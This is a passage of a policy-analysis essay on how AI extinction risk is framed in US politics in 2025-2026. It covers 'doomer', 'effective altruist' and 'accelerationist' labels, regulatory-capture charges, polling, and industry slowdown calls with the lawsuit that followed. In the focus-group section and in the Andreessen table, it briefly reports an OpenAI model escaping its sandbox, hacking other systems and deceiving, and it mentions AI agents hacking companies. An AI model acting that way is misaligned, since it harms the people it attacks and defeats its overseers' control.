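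If extinction warnings move so few people, they can hardly be using up the public's willingness to protest. Officials may respond differently. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also mentions that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. Legislators' time is scarcer than the public's concern, so the distraction argument is more plausible for legislators than for the public.

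None of these tests is neutral academic work. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They believe the extinction risk is real, but recommend talking about jobs and children because they think this is more likely to bring about rules that would reduce it. That advice exposes campaigners to a criticism made by Andrew Ng, an AI scientist and entrepreneur. His article *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* cites a British message test as evidence that an "anti-AI coalition" picks whatever alarms people. Ng respects those who sincerely fear extinction, although he thinks they are wrong. He groups together people who predict catastrophe, environmental campaigners and AI companies that want rules against open-source competitors, though they have little in common. But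 voters have some reason to trust a group less if they learn that it used a survey to choose which worries to raise.

### The complaint in reverse

Some people who fear extinction believe their own concerns are being crowded out. According to *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, factions with smaller concerns took over the name "AI safety", which had belonged to people worried about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* rejects most distraction claims but makes an exception for this one. It argues that the ethics camp's concerns have made the word "safety" so unpopular with the Trump administration and many in Congress that it is hard to get them to listen to warnings about extinction, although they are willing to engage once someone can explain. This claim is more about reputation than attention, and the post asserts it without giving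 evidence, such as cases of officials who dismissed a catastrophe proposal because they mistook it for an ethics one.

A reader commenting under the same post argues that people who think bias or unemployment is the real problem will draw money and talent away from work on controlling AI, whereas a halt to AI development would help with both kinds of problem. Richards and colleagues say the reverse, that concentrating on extinction can hinder work on known harms but "the converse is not true". One of their examples is a limit on releasing models openly, which might stop a dangerous system from spreading but would make it harder to inspect models or challenge monopolies. Work on detecting manipulation by AI, however, would help now and later.

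Each side thinks its own programme would take care of the other's problem. But if resources are limited, work on either problem takes resources from the other. Richards and colleagues can deny that work on present harms distracts from extinction risk only because they consider extinction very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent would call the same work a distraction. The dispute therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, where the two sides disagree about how large the danger is.

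Hoes and Gilardi report how extinction headlines affect concern about immediate harms, but not the reverse. They also had a group read about immediate harms and then rate existential risks, and their data are public, so someone could check the reverse effect fairly easily.

The most relevant evidence so far comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, then turned to catastrophe. In the first round, it relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second, Engagious replaced these warnings with a recent incident in which an OpenAI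 model escaped its sandbox (a sealed test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Many participants were horrified and no longer saw catastrophic risk as fearmongering.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole shift. The order of the script still counts against the reverse complaint, that talk of present harms distracts from extinction risk, because participants heard about present harms first and then took catastrophe more seriously. The incident is also hard to assign to either camp. It was a present harm, a break-in with real victims, but it happened because a system got out of its developer's control.

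Participants in the first round supported all six measures against catastrophe that Engagious asked them about, whether or not they feared one. The measures included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

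## "Doomer" and "effective altruist" as charges against regulation

Many voters want the government to test AI systems whether or not they fear extinction, which is awkward for opponents of regulation. Instead of arguing against the tests, opponents can tell voters not to trust the people who propose them, for example by calling those people "doomers" or "effective altruists". Calling someone a doomer casts doubt on their judgement, while calling them an effective altruist suggests that they work for a movement with its own plans.

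### How the names became charges

Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's best-known donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt on 11 November 2022 owing its customers billions of dollars. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, traces his involvement in the movement to a 2012 lunch with William MacAskill, one of its founders. The fraud had nothing to do with AI safety, but it made people more willing to believe that the movement's charity hid other aims. In 2024, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quoted the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who thinks the campaign against global poverty was a respectable front for transhumanism and work on extinction risk. Some leaders may have used it that way, but the charity was real, and Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, cites an estimate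 by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that its donors' money has saved about 340,000 lives.

A year after the bankruptcy, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA, and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the board's "religion of 'effective altruism'". Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not driven their decision. By then, many investors already associated EA with people willing to wreck a valuable company over a hypothetical danger.

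David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also alleged a commercial motive. On 14 October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on "appropriate fear" of AI, Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation.

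The Pentagon's hostility began with a contract dispute in February 2026, when it wanted Anthropic to drop limits on military use of its models and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using EA's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes this alongside attacks from September, but Hegseth had a separate grievance that did not depend on anyone's views about extinction.

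The September campaign followed alarming news about AI. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) appeared on 9 September, days after OpenAI's leaders had said that AI was entering an uncontrollable phase. AI agents had hacked outside companies. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined Amodei in calling for slower development. In mid-September the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called EA ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

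On 14 September, Palantir's chief technology officer called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). Sankar compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims a right to decide the future for everyone else.

Ten days later, Curi and Caputo reported on a memo circulating in the White House. In it, an outside political adviser to Trump wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a jab at some effective altruists' concern for animal welfare. The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela as builders of the EA network. It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but does not directly connect Amodei with any of them.

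Lumping associates AI regulation with issues on which conservatives already have opinions. A conservative who has no opinion about testing AI models, for example, probably has one about abortion. EA's membership makes the association easier, since 70 percent of respondents to a 2024 survey that Forlini cites leaned left.

### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. The argument against AI safety advocates has three steps:

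1. The warnings come from people with ties to a few AI companies.
2. The rules those people want would burden the companies' rivals.
3. The warnings are therefore a business tactic.

Critics often combine the charge that calls for regulation are a business tactic with the complaint about ideology. The two don't fit together well, because Lenin's vanguard believed in the revolution, while a business tactic requires no belief. A pattern that the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 offers one way to reconcile them. Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of sincere conviction and the bootleggers because they make money from it. On this view, effective altruists could be sincere while Anthropic profits from the regulation they support.

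Many of the people who gave warnings in September 2026 had ties to AI companies. Amodei and Altman run such companies, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from one. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Stanford Review, alleges a "premeditated effort" by a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups to win support for a slowdown. Sacks went further and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

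But most political campaigns are premeditated. Evidence of planning shows that the warnings had organisers, but showing that the organisers did not believe them would take other evidence, such as internal messages. The premise also leaves out prominent people who don't work for AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor.

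Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, fits the charge even less well. He is well known for saying that AI companies exaggerate what their products can do, so he has little reason to help them advertise. He shares Sacks's suspicion of the large companies but, unlike Sacks, concludes that they should be regulated, and he asked the Senate to do so in May 2023. At the same hearing he warned against rules that looked like action but only kept small companies out, and he proposed giving independent scientists a role in oversight to guard against capture.

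A rule's wording determines whether it favours the companies that ask for it. If every developer must pay $2 million for an audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it and one with $10 million spends 20 percent. A legislature can avoid this disparity by exempting small developers. In his October 2025 reply to Sacks, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

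In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026), a column published after Anthropic's stock-market listing valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, Wilcox accuses the company of pushing restrictions that would disadvantage competitors and of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't withdraw such a model after release or monitor how people use it. Anthropic could comply with a law that required both, because it keeps its models on its own servers, but an open-weight competitor couldn't, whatever its size. An exemption for start-ups therefore doesn't answer Wilcox's complaint. Such a law might still be a good one, because a model that nobody can withdraw is more dangerous if it turns out to help people build weapons, but legislators should know that Anthropic would gain from it.

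A limit on training the most powerful models would restrict the leading companies first, so critics make a different charge against it. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of trying to form a cartel by pretending they need antitrust law suspended. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down at all.

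The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors without making the world safer. Two companies can each prefer that both slow down and still refuse to go first. This is a good reason for a limit that applies to everyone, but a private agreement could still do harm. Companies that agreed to delay new models could save billions on research and preserve their lead, which is the kind of bargain antitrust law is meant to prevent. A limit that the government set and enforced would avoid most of that problem.

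**From motive to truth.** Even if both premises were true, it wouldn't follow that the danger is invented, although a motive does affect how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some danger is real. A company that profits from alarm would warn about it 90 percent of the time if it were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 27 percent. A scientist with nothing to gain might warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and only 10 percent of the time if it weren't, so the scientist's warning should raise the estimate from 20 to 69 percent.

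If the legislator learns that the company stands to profit, its warning loses most of its value as evidence. But the legislator still has no reason to put the risk below 20 percent, so it is a mistake to treat capture as proof that AI is safe.

People who call the danger a hoax deserve the same skepticism. Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, and Sacks has spent his career investing in technology companies. If having a stake makes people unreliable judges of the danger, someone without a stake should run the tests. The capture argument therefore supports independent testing fairly well, but it gives little reason to leave the companies alone.

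Some critics attribute other motives to the companies. Strom (2026), in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies*, adds that they want bailouts. Many people suspect the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. The events of autumn 2026 are evidence against that theory. Amodei's warnings made him a target of the president's allies shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which Curi and Caputo called a worry for investors. But the listing went ahead and broke records, so the warnings can't have hurt the business much.

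### Why effective altruists

In his essay *The Devil You Know*, written in the second half of 2025, Leicht starts by asking why Sacks kept attacking effective altruists when safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology and least left-wing of the tech right's opponents. People who want to protect jobs from AI, or keep children away from chatbots, are often far more hostile to the technology.

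Leicht's explanation is that "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". If Sacks dismissed worries about jobs or mental health in the same tone, he would insult powerful Republican legislators, who might then question why the tech right has so much influence over the president. The tech right is especially careful about fights inside the party because it brings the coalition expertise, business ties and money but very few votes.

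This explains why the attack is easy to make, but Leicht doesn't offer it as the only cause. He also mentions old quarrels within Silicon Valley and mistakes by the safety movement, including hasty political alliances. The ease of the attack can't explain the timing of the September campaign, which came straight after the calls for a slowdown, or why the campaign singled out Amodei when Altman and Musk had made similar calls. According to Curi and Caputo, Trump's allies thought Amodei's politics made him an easy foil, and the administration had already fallen out with Anthropic.

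Leicht's account does fit the fact that the campaign did not attack concern about AI safety itself. By September 2026 that concern had supporters in both parties, and a majority of Trump's own voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Attacking it would have offended many of them, while attacking effective altruists offended almost nobody in his party.

### Too close to the companies

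Some critics of effective altruism (EA) think it wants too little regulation. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines take charge of what comes next, and wants "humanists" to lead instead. In the same magazine, AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction, so opposition to EA isn't a reliable sign of opposition to safety rules.

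Torres, who shares the complaint about money, considers Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expected its listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. Sacks and Wilcox also start from ties between EA and Anthropic but conclude that the movement's supporters will ask for too many rules, while Williams concludes that they won't stop the company. The ties can't support both predictions equally well. A person who owns Anthropic shares has a reason to favour rules that hurt its competitors and to oppose a ban on what it sells. If financial interest guides shareholders, they should support tests that Anthropic can pass and stay silent about a halt. A person who has a stake in the company but campaigns for a halt gives little support to either accusation.

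The worry about handing the future to AI became national news on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. The usual analogy is to self-driving cars, where insisting on driving yourself looks selfish if the statistics show that the machine is safer.

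Mills supported the report with Amodei's public statements. In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

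Rival executives objected to handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay" with it, and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Altman calling it a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

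The distinction between governing and finishing a task is reasonable, and it answers the examples of the cars and the cancer drugs. It works less well for an economy in which AI decides who deserves what, because distributing resources is a large part of what governments do. But Amodei described that economy as one possibility, and suggested that the AI might base its decisions on human values. Mills's evidence shows that Amodei has thought about handing over a great deal to AI and finds some of it attractive, but not that he wants to abolish human government. The views of some employees also aren't company policy.

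Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports that Amodei in turn accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. A year earlier, Sacks had made much the same accusation against Anthropic, that its principles were a sales technique. Amodei's accusation has the same weakness as Sacks's, since human control may still be worth having even if Altman gains customers by praising it.

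The dispute also shows how easily an idea common across an industry can be attributed to one faction. In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he attributed this consensus to the AI industry as a whole, and said people shared it because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. A week later he told Axios that the view was extraordinarily common "in AI safety circles". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second shifts attention from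 the whole industry, including OpenAI, mostly to OpenAI's competitor.

### Disowning, keeping or replacing the name

Anthropic's leaders disown the label "effective altruist". Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles Anthropic trains its models on, said EA was "not a theme of the organization", and Dario Amodei has insisted he isn't a member.

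Disowning the "effective altruist" label did not prevent the memo, and opponents can still cite marriages, early donors and old friendships, whatever Anthropic calls itself. A denial can also look like concealment, and Gleiberman made that charge about the movement's whole public image. Anthropic would probably do better to describe the ties openly and explain which decisions they do and don't affect.

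The forum post *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. According to the post, they do this partly because they want to build large organisations and political alliances, and a niche ideology gets in the way. Separating AI safety from shrimp welfare and foreign aid makes it easier to ally with conservatives, but it also leaves those other causes with fewer supporters, and the post calls this path dangerous.

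Olvera keeps the name and argues that the public is judging EA by its loudest minority. Many members, even some who work on AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also keeps the name. It rejects both a quiet decline and a return to the original charities, and proposes that EA make the transition to advanced AI part of its identity. This would be more candid than Anthropic's approach, but it would also confirm the opponents' picture of EA as an AI movement and make Olvera's defence harder.

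### Whether the charge works

Forlini observes that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, which would mean the campaign backfired, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But the poll was taken too early to measure the campaign's effect. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the interview dates as 13 to 15 September. Sankar's essay came out on 14 September, and the White House memo did not circulate until the following week, so most of the 2,064 respondents had probably heard little or nothing of the campaign.

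The 63 percent consists of 17 percent who thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain, 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it, 48 percent to 31 percent. About half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. This suggests that a minority was already receptive to the capture argument before the campaign was properly under way.

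Later polls also found that the public was worried. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In early October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control and few had confidence in either party to manage it.

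Politico and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so the difference between 63 and 73 percent should not be read as a rise. Politico asked people to rate a risk that AI would destroy humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether they were concerned that it could potentially threaten human survival. It is easier to be somewhat concerned about a possibility than to call it a moderate risk.

Only Quinnipiac offers a proper comparison over time, because it had also asked one of its questions in March 2026. By the end of September, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. Six months of frightening news could have pushed the figure up while two weeks of attacks on effective altruists pushed it down, or neither may have had much effect. The question was also about daily life, which isn't what effective altruists were warning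 about.

Even a large change would be hard to attribute to the label. The warnings from inside Anthropic, the hacking incidents and the attacks on effective altruism all reached the public within a few weeks of each other, and the published results include no question about effective altruism. A pollster could measure the label's effect by asking two randomly chosen groups about the same safety rule and telling only one that effective altruists support it.

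An easier test is to track the gap between the parties' voters over time. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, and 44 and 58 percent respectively favoured a pause. If the label works because Republicans take it as a sign of which side they are on, those gaps should widen. The interviews took place early enough in the campaign to make a reasonable baseline.

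Quinnipiac's other results suggest that attacking effective altruism may not address much of the public's concern about AI. Respondents worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm themselves, 52 percent to 33 percent. Seventy-four percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A voter with that distrust may readily believe that Amodei is manipulating Congress and respond by asking for stricter control of him. Eighty-six percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

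The campaign may have been aimed at a much smaller audience. Curi and Caputo report that the adviser drafted the memo for Trump himself to read. The memo did not keep Amodei away from Trump. On 29 September, five days after their article, Amodei was at the White House with other AI executives while Trump spoke to the press. Trump refused an international slowdown, but he did so before the memo began to circulate.

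## Accelerationists and the companies grouped with them

Supporters of regulation also have a broad name for their opponents, "accelerationist." It fits the small group that chose it. It is much less accurate for the AI industry, the Trump administration and scientists who doubt that AI will cause extinction, though critics apply it to them too.

### An argument from physics

Two pseudonymous writers set out the philosophy of effective accelerationism (e/acc) in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022). "Beff Jezos" is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI chip company. The two writers start from thermodynamics, arguing that matter tends to organise itself to capture usable energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, dispersed heat). In their account, life does this, intelligent life does it better, and a market economy does it better still,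 because competition sends resources to whichever organisations use them well. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* replied by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because nature intends her body to nourish younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about nature, that is no reason to let her die. The physics doesn't clearly favour intelligence either, since a wildfire disperses in hours the energy that a forest took decades to store.

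Jezos and bayeslord base their case for markets on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. They infer that a society should allow as many different experiments as possible. But selection only works if some of the population survives the failures. If 100 companies each run an experiment with an independent 1 percent chance of a disaster nobody can recover from, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Variety is an advantage when a failed product loses only its investors' money, and Jezos and bayeslord don't explain why advanced AI would be like that.

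They also argue that regulators' interventions misfire because they rely on simple models of a chaotic system. This is a good objection to planning an economy but a weak one to most individual rules, such as the bans on leaded petrol, which governments introduced without modelling all of petrol's effects.

The boldest claim made by effective accelerationists (e/acc) is that their movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. They expect intelligence to move into machines, and think people needn't fear intelligent machines that lack consciousness, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this prediction, and even if it is true, it will reassure only people who don't mind what happens to humans.

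### Andreessen's version

Marc Andreessen published his first essay on the subject, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), in June 2023. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that a "hysterical freakout" in Washington prompted the essay. Four months later, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which contains the sentence "We believe in accelerationism" and lists Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

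Andreessen disagrees about what AI is with Jezos and bayeslord, two of the people he names as patron saints of techno-optimism. He describes AI as a program that people own and control, and says it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Jezos and bayeslord look forward to minds that exist outside the human body. A voter who wants people to stay in charge could accept Andreessen's view and still be appalled by theirs.

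| Andreessen's premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has improved nearly every part of life, and AI will supply more of it | Intelligence also gave people better weapons, as the essayist Alan Jacobs points out in his notes on the essay |
| AI is code without goals, so it cannot decide to kill anyone | Harm doesn't require a will: an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, whatever it did or didn't want |
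| Technology lowers prices, and people spend what they save on things that create new jobs | The new jobs may pay too little: if software does a year's bookkeeping for $500, few clients will pay a person much more |
| Criminals will misuse AI, but their crimes are already illegal and defenders can use AI too | Courts punish people afterwards, which is too late for an engineered pandemic |
| China will dominate AI unless America builds as fast as it can | Andreessen also wants no barriers to open-source AI, which Chinese companies can download |

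Andreessen adds that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths, and calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder". If AI would save a million people a year, a government that delayed it by a year would lose a million lives. But the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by more than one in 8,000. Andreessen's accusation therefore depends on the risk being close to zero, or on the extra year doing almost nothing to reduce it.

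### People who share some of the conclusions

In April 2023, ITPro Today's list of factions included "AGI believers" but not accelerationists. The believers, mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, were excited about building general AI but also cared about safety.

The tech right in government has been less consistent than the manifesto. Leicht points out that when the administration had to write policy, it produced the AI Action Plan, which makes some progress on safety. In September 2026, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most capable models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release, which Jezos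 and bayeslord would call top-down control.

People who want companies to publish model weights often have reasons unrelated to the speed of AI development. A university laboratory may want to inspect a model, and a small country may not want to depend on an American supplier. A law could cap the size of training runs and still let developers publish whatever they trained.

Doubting that AI will cause extinction is different from welcoming machine successors. *Why They Disagree* uses language models to extract arguments from podcast interviews, including those of Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who considers catastrophic risk manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive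 lead. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Events could therefore change either man's mind, whereas evidence about accidents would do little to persuade someone who welcomes machine successors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to split the camp by giving part of it a new name, "d/acc", in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, and to be cautious about superhuman AI. He had earlier given money to Yudkowsky's institute, according to ITPro Today, so he is hard to place on either side. Andreessen also calls for defensive uses of AI in his plan, but he wants AI developed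 at full speed.

Buterin's distinction between defensive and offensive technology works better for vaccines than for software, because a program that finds security holes can help attackers or defenders, depending on who runs it first. Still, the term "d/acc" lets people say they like technology but fear some of it, which is hard to do with the labels "accelerationist" and "doomer."

### Five companies

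Treating "the AI industry" as one actor hides disagreements among companies about regulation. Developers had to choose publicly whether to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

| Company | A stated position on rules | EU code, 2025 | Call to slow down, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants federal rules for every frontier developer | Signed | Made the call |
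| OpenAI | Welcomes a federal framework with consistent safety requirements | Signed | Altman agreed |
| Google DeepMind | Google warned that EU rules could slow AI in Europe | Google signed | Hassabis agreed |
| Meta | Said the EU code went far beyond the AI Act | Refused | Not among the companies the subscribers sued |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen's 2023 plan: let companies build as fast as they can | Not a developer | Andreessen had condemned any slowdown in 2023 |

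These positions were taken at different times, and some are more binding than others. Signing a code creates some obligations, while agreeing with a rival on social media creates almost none. Andreessen's essays carry a notice that the views are not his firm's, although he says in the first that he and the firm will back AI's builders completely.

Even one company can pull in several directions. OpenAI's chief executive backed the slowdown, although its president helps fund the tech right's campaigns.

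A legislator who ignores these differences loses useful information. If Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access to their models, for example, a competitor will find it harder to argue that such access is unworkable. The legislator may also misjudge who will fight a bill. A fixed audit fee hurts the start-ups in an investor's portfolio, while a cap on training hurts the leading developers and the companies that sell them chips.

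The best case for grouping the companies together is that they face the same incentives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the race for market share and investors' money pushes all of them towards recklessness, and notes that Anthropic, then preparing to sell shares, was winning that race. On this view, it hardly matters whether Amodei is sincere. Shared incentives are a good reason to make a rule bind every company, but legislators can't use them to predict which companies will support it.

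### The slowdown calls and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, summarises its three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman agreed within hours and promised the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also agreed.

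Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement, with other forces still pushing for acceleration. The agreement was also weaker than it looked, because Altman firmly promised only access for evaluators, which would not necessarily slow anything, and Musk made no promise in his three-word statement. Two days later, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Grech observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea since.

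Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued in federal court in Northern California on 18 September on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable.

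Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the subscribers trace the coordination to July in their complaint, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The subscribers object to the companies agreeing among themselves. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

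Proving such an agreement may be difficult. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar conduct by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. The four men's public replies to each other help the subscribers' case, but the companies can point out that the men promised very little. A safety defence would probably fail, because in 1978 the same court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public. The companies would therefore do better to deny that they agreed than to argue that the agreement was good for people.

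The suit doesn't fit the usual labels. It challenges a slowdown, as an accelerationist might, but the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

The legal risk gives the companies a reason to seek a law instead of a private deal. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin. Amodei has kept asking Congress to act, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his call was poorly received outside Anthropic.

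### Whether the label helps

The word "accelerationist", used narrowly, probably helps supporters of oversight somewhat. Andreessen adopted it himself, so he can hardly call it a slur, and it ties him to an unpopular aim. In the September Politico poll, more Americans wanted to pause AI development than to continue it. The poll didn't test the word, so the word's effect on voters is a guess.

Applying the label broadly can drive away people whose help would be useful. Leicht urged safety advocates to seek a deal with the tech right, whose officials at least understand the technology. He warned that populists would probably replace them and might regulate worse. He also thought division within the Republican coalition gave outsiders room to influence policy. He made these arguments about political incentives in 2025, before the midterm elections changed the balance of power.

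The elections weakened the tech right in Congress, but Republican votes still matter. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that an AI law must also survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even a united Democratic party could need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, and calling all Republicans accelerationists would not help to find them.

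It is hard to name a law that passed or failed because of the word "accelerationist". The tech right's main legislative aim, a federal override of state AI laws, failed in July 2025, but the populists who helped defeat it had older objections. Leicht expected future attacks on the tech right to use other words, such as "tech billionaires" and "transhumanists". A Republican populist could cite these as reasons to oppose a bill without explaining what e/acc is.

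## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

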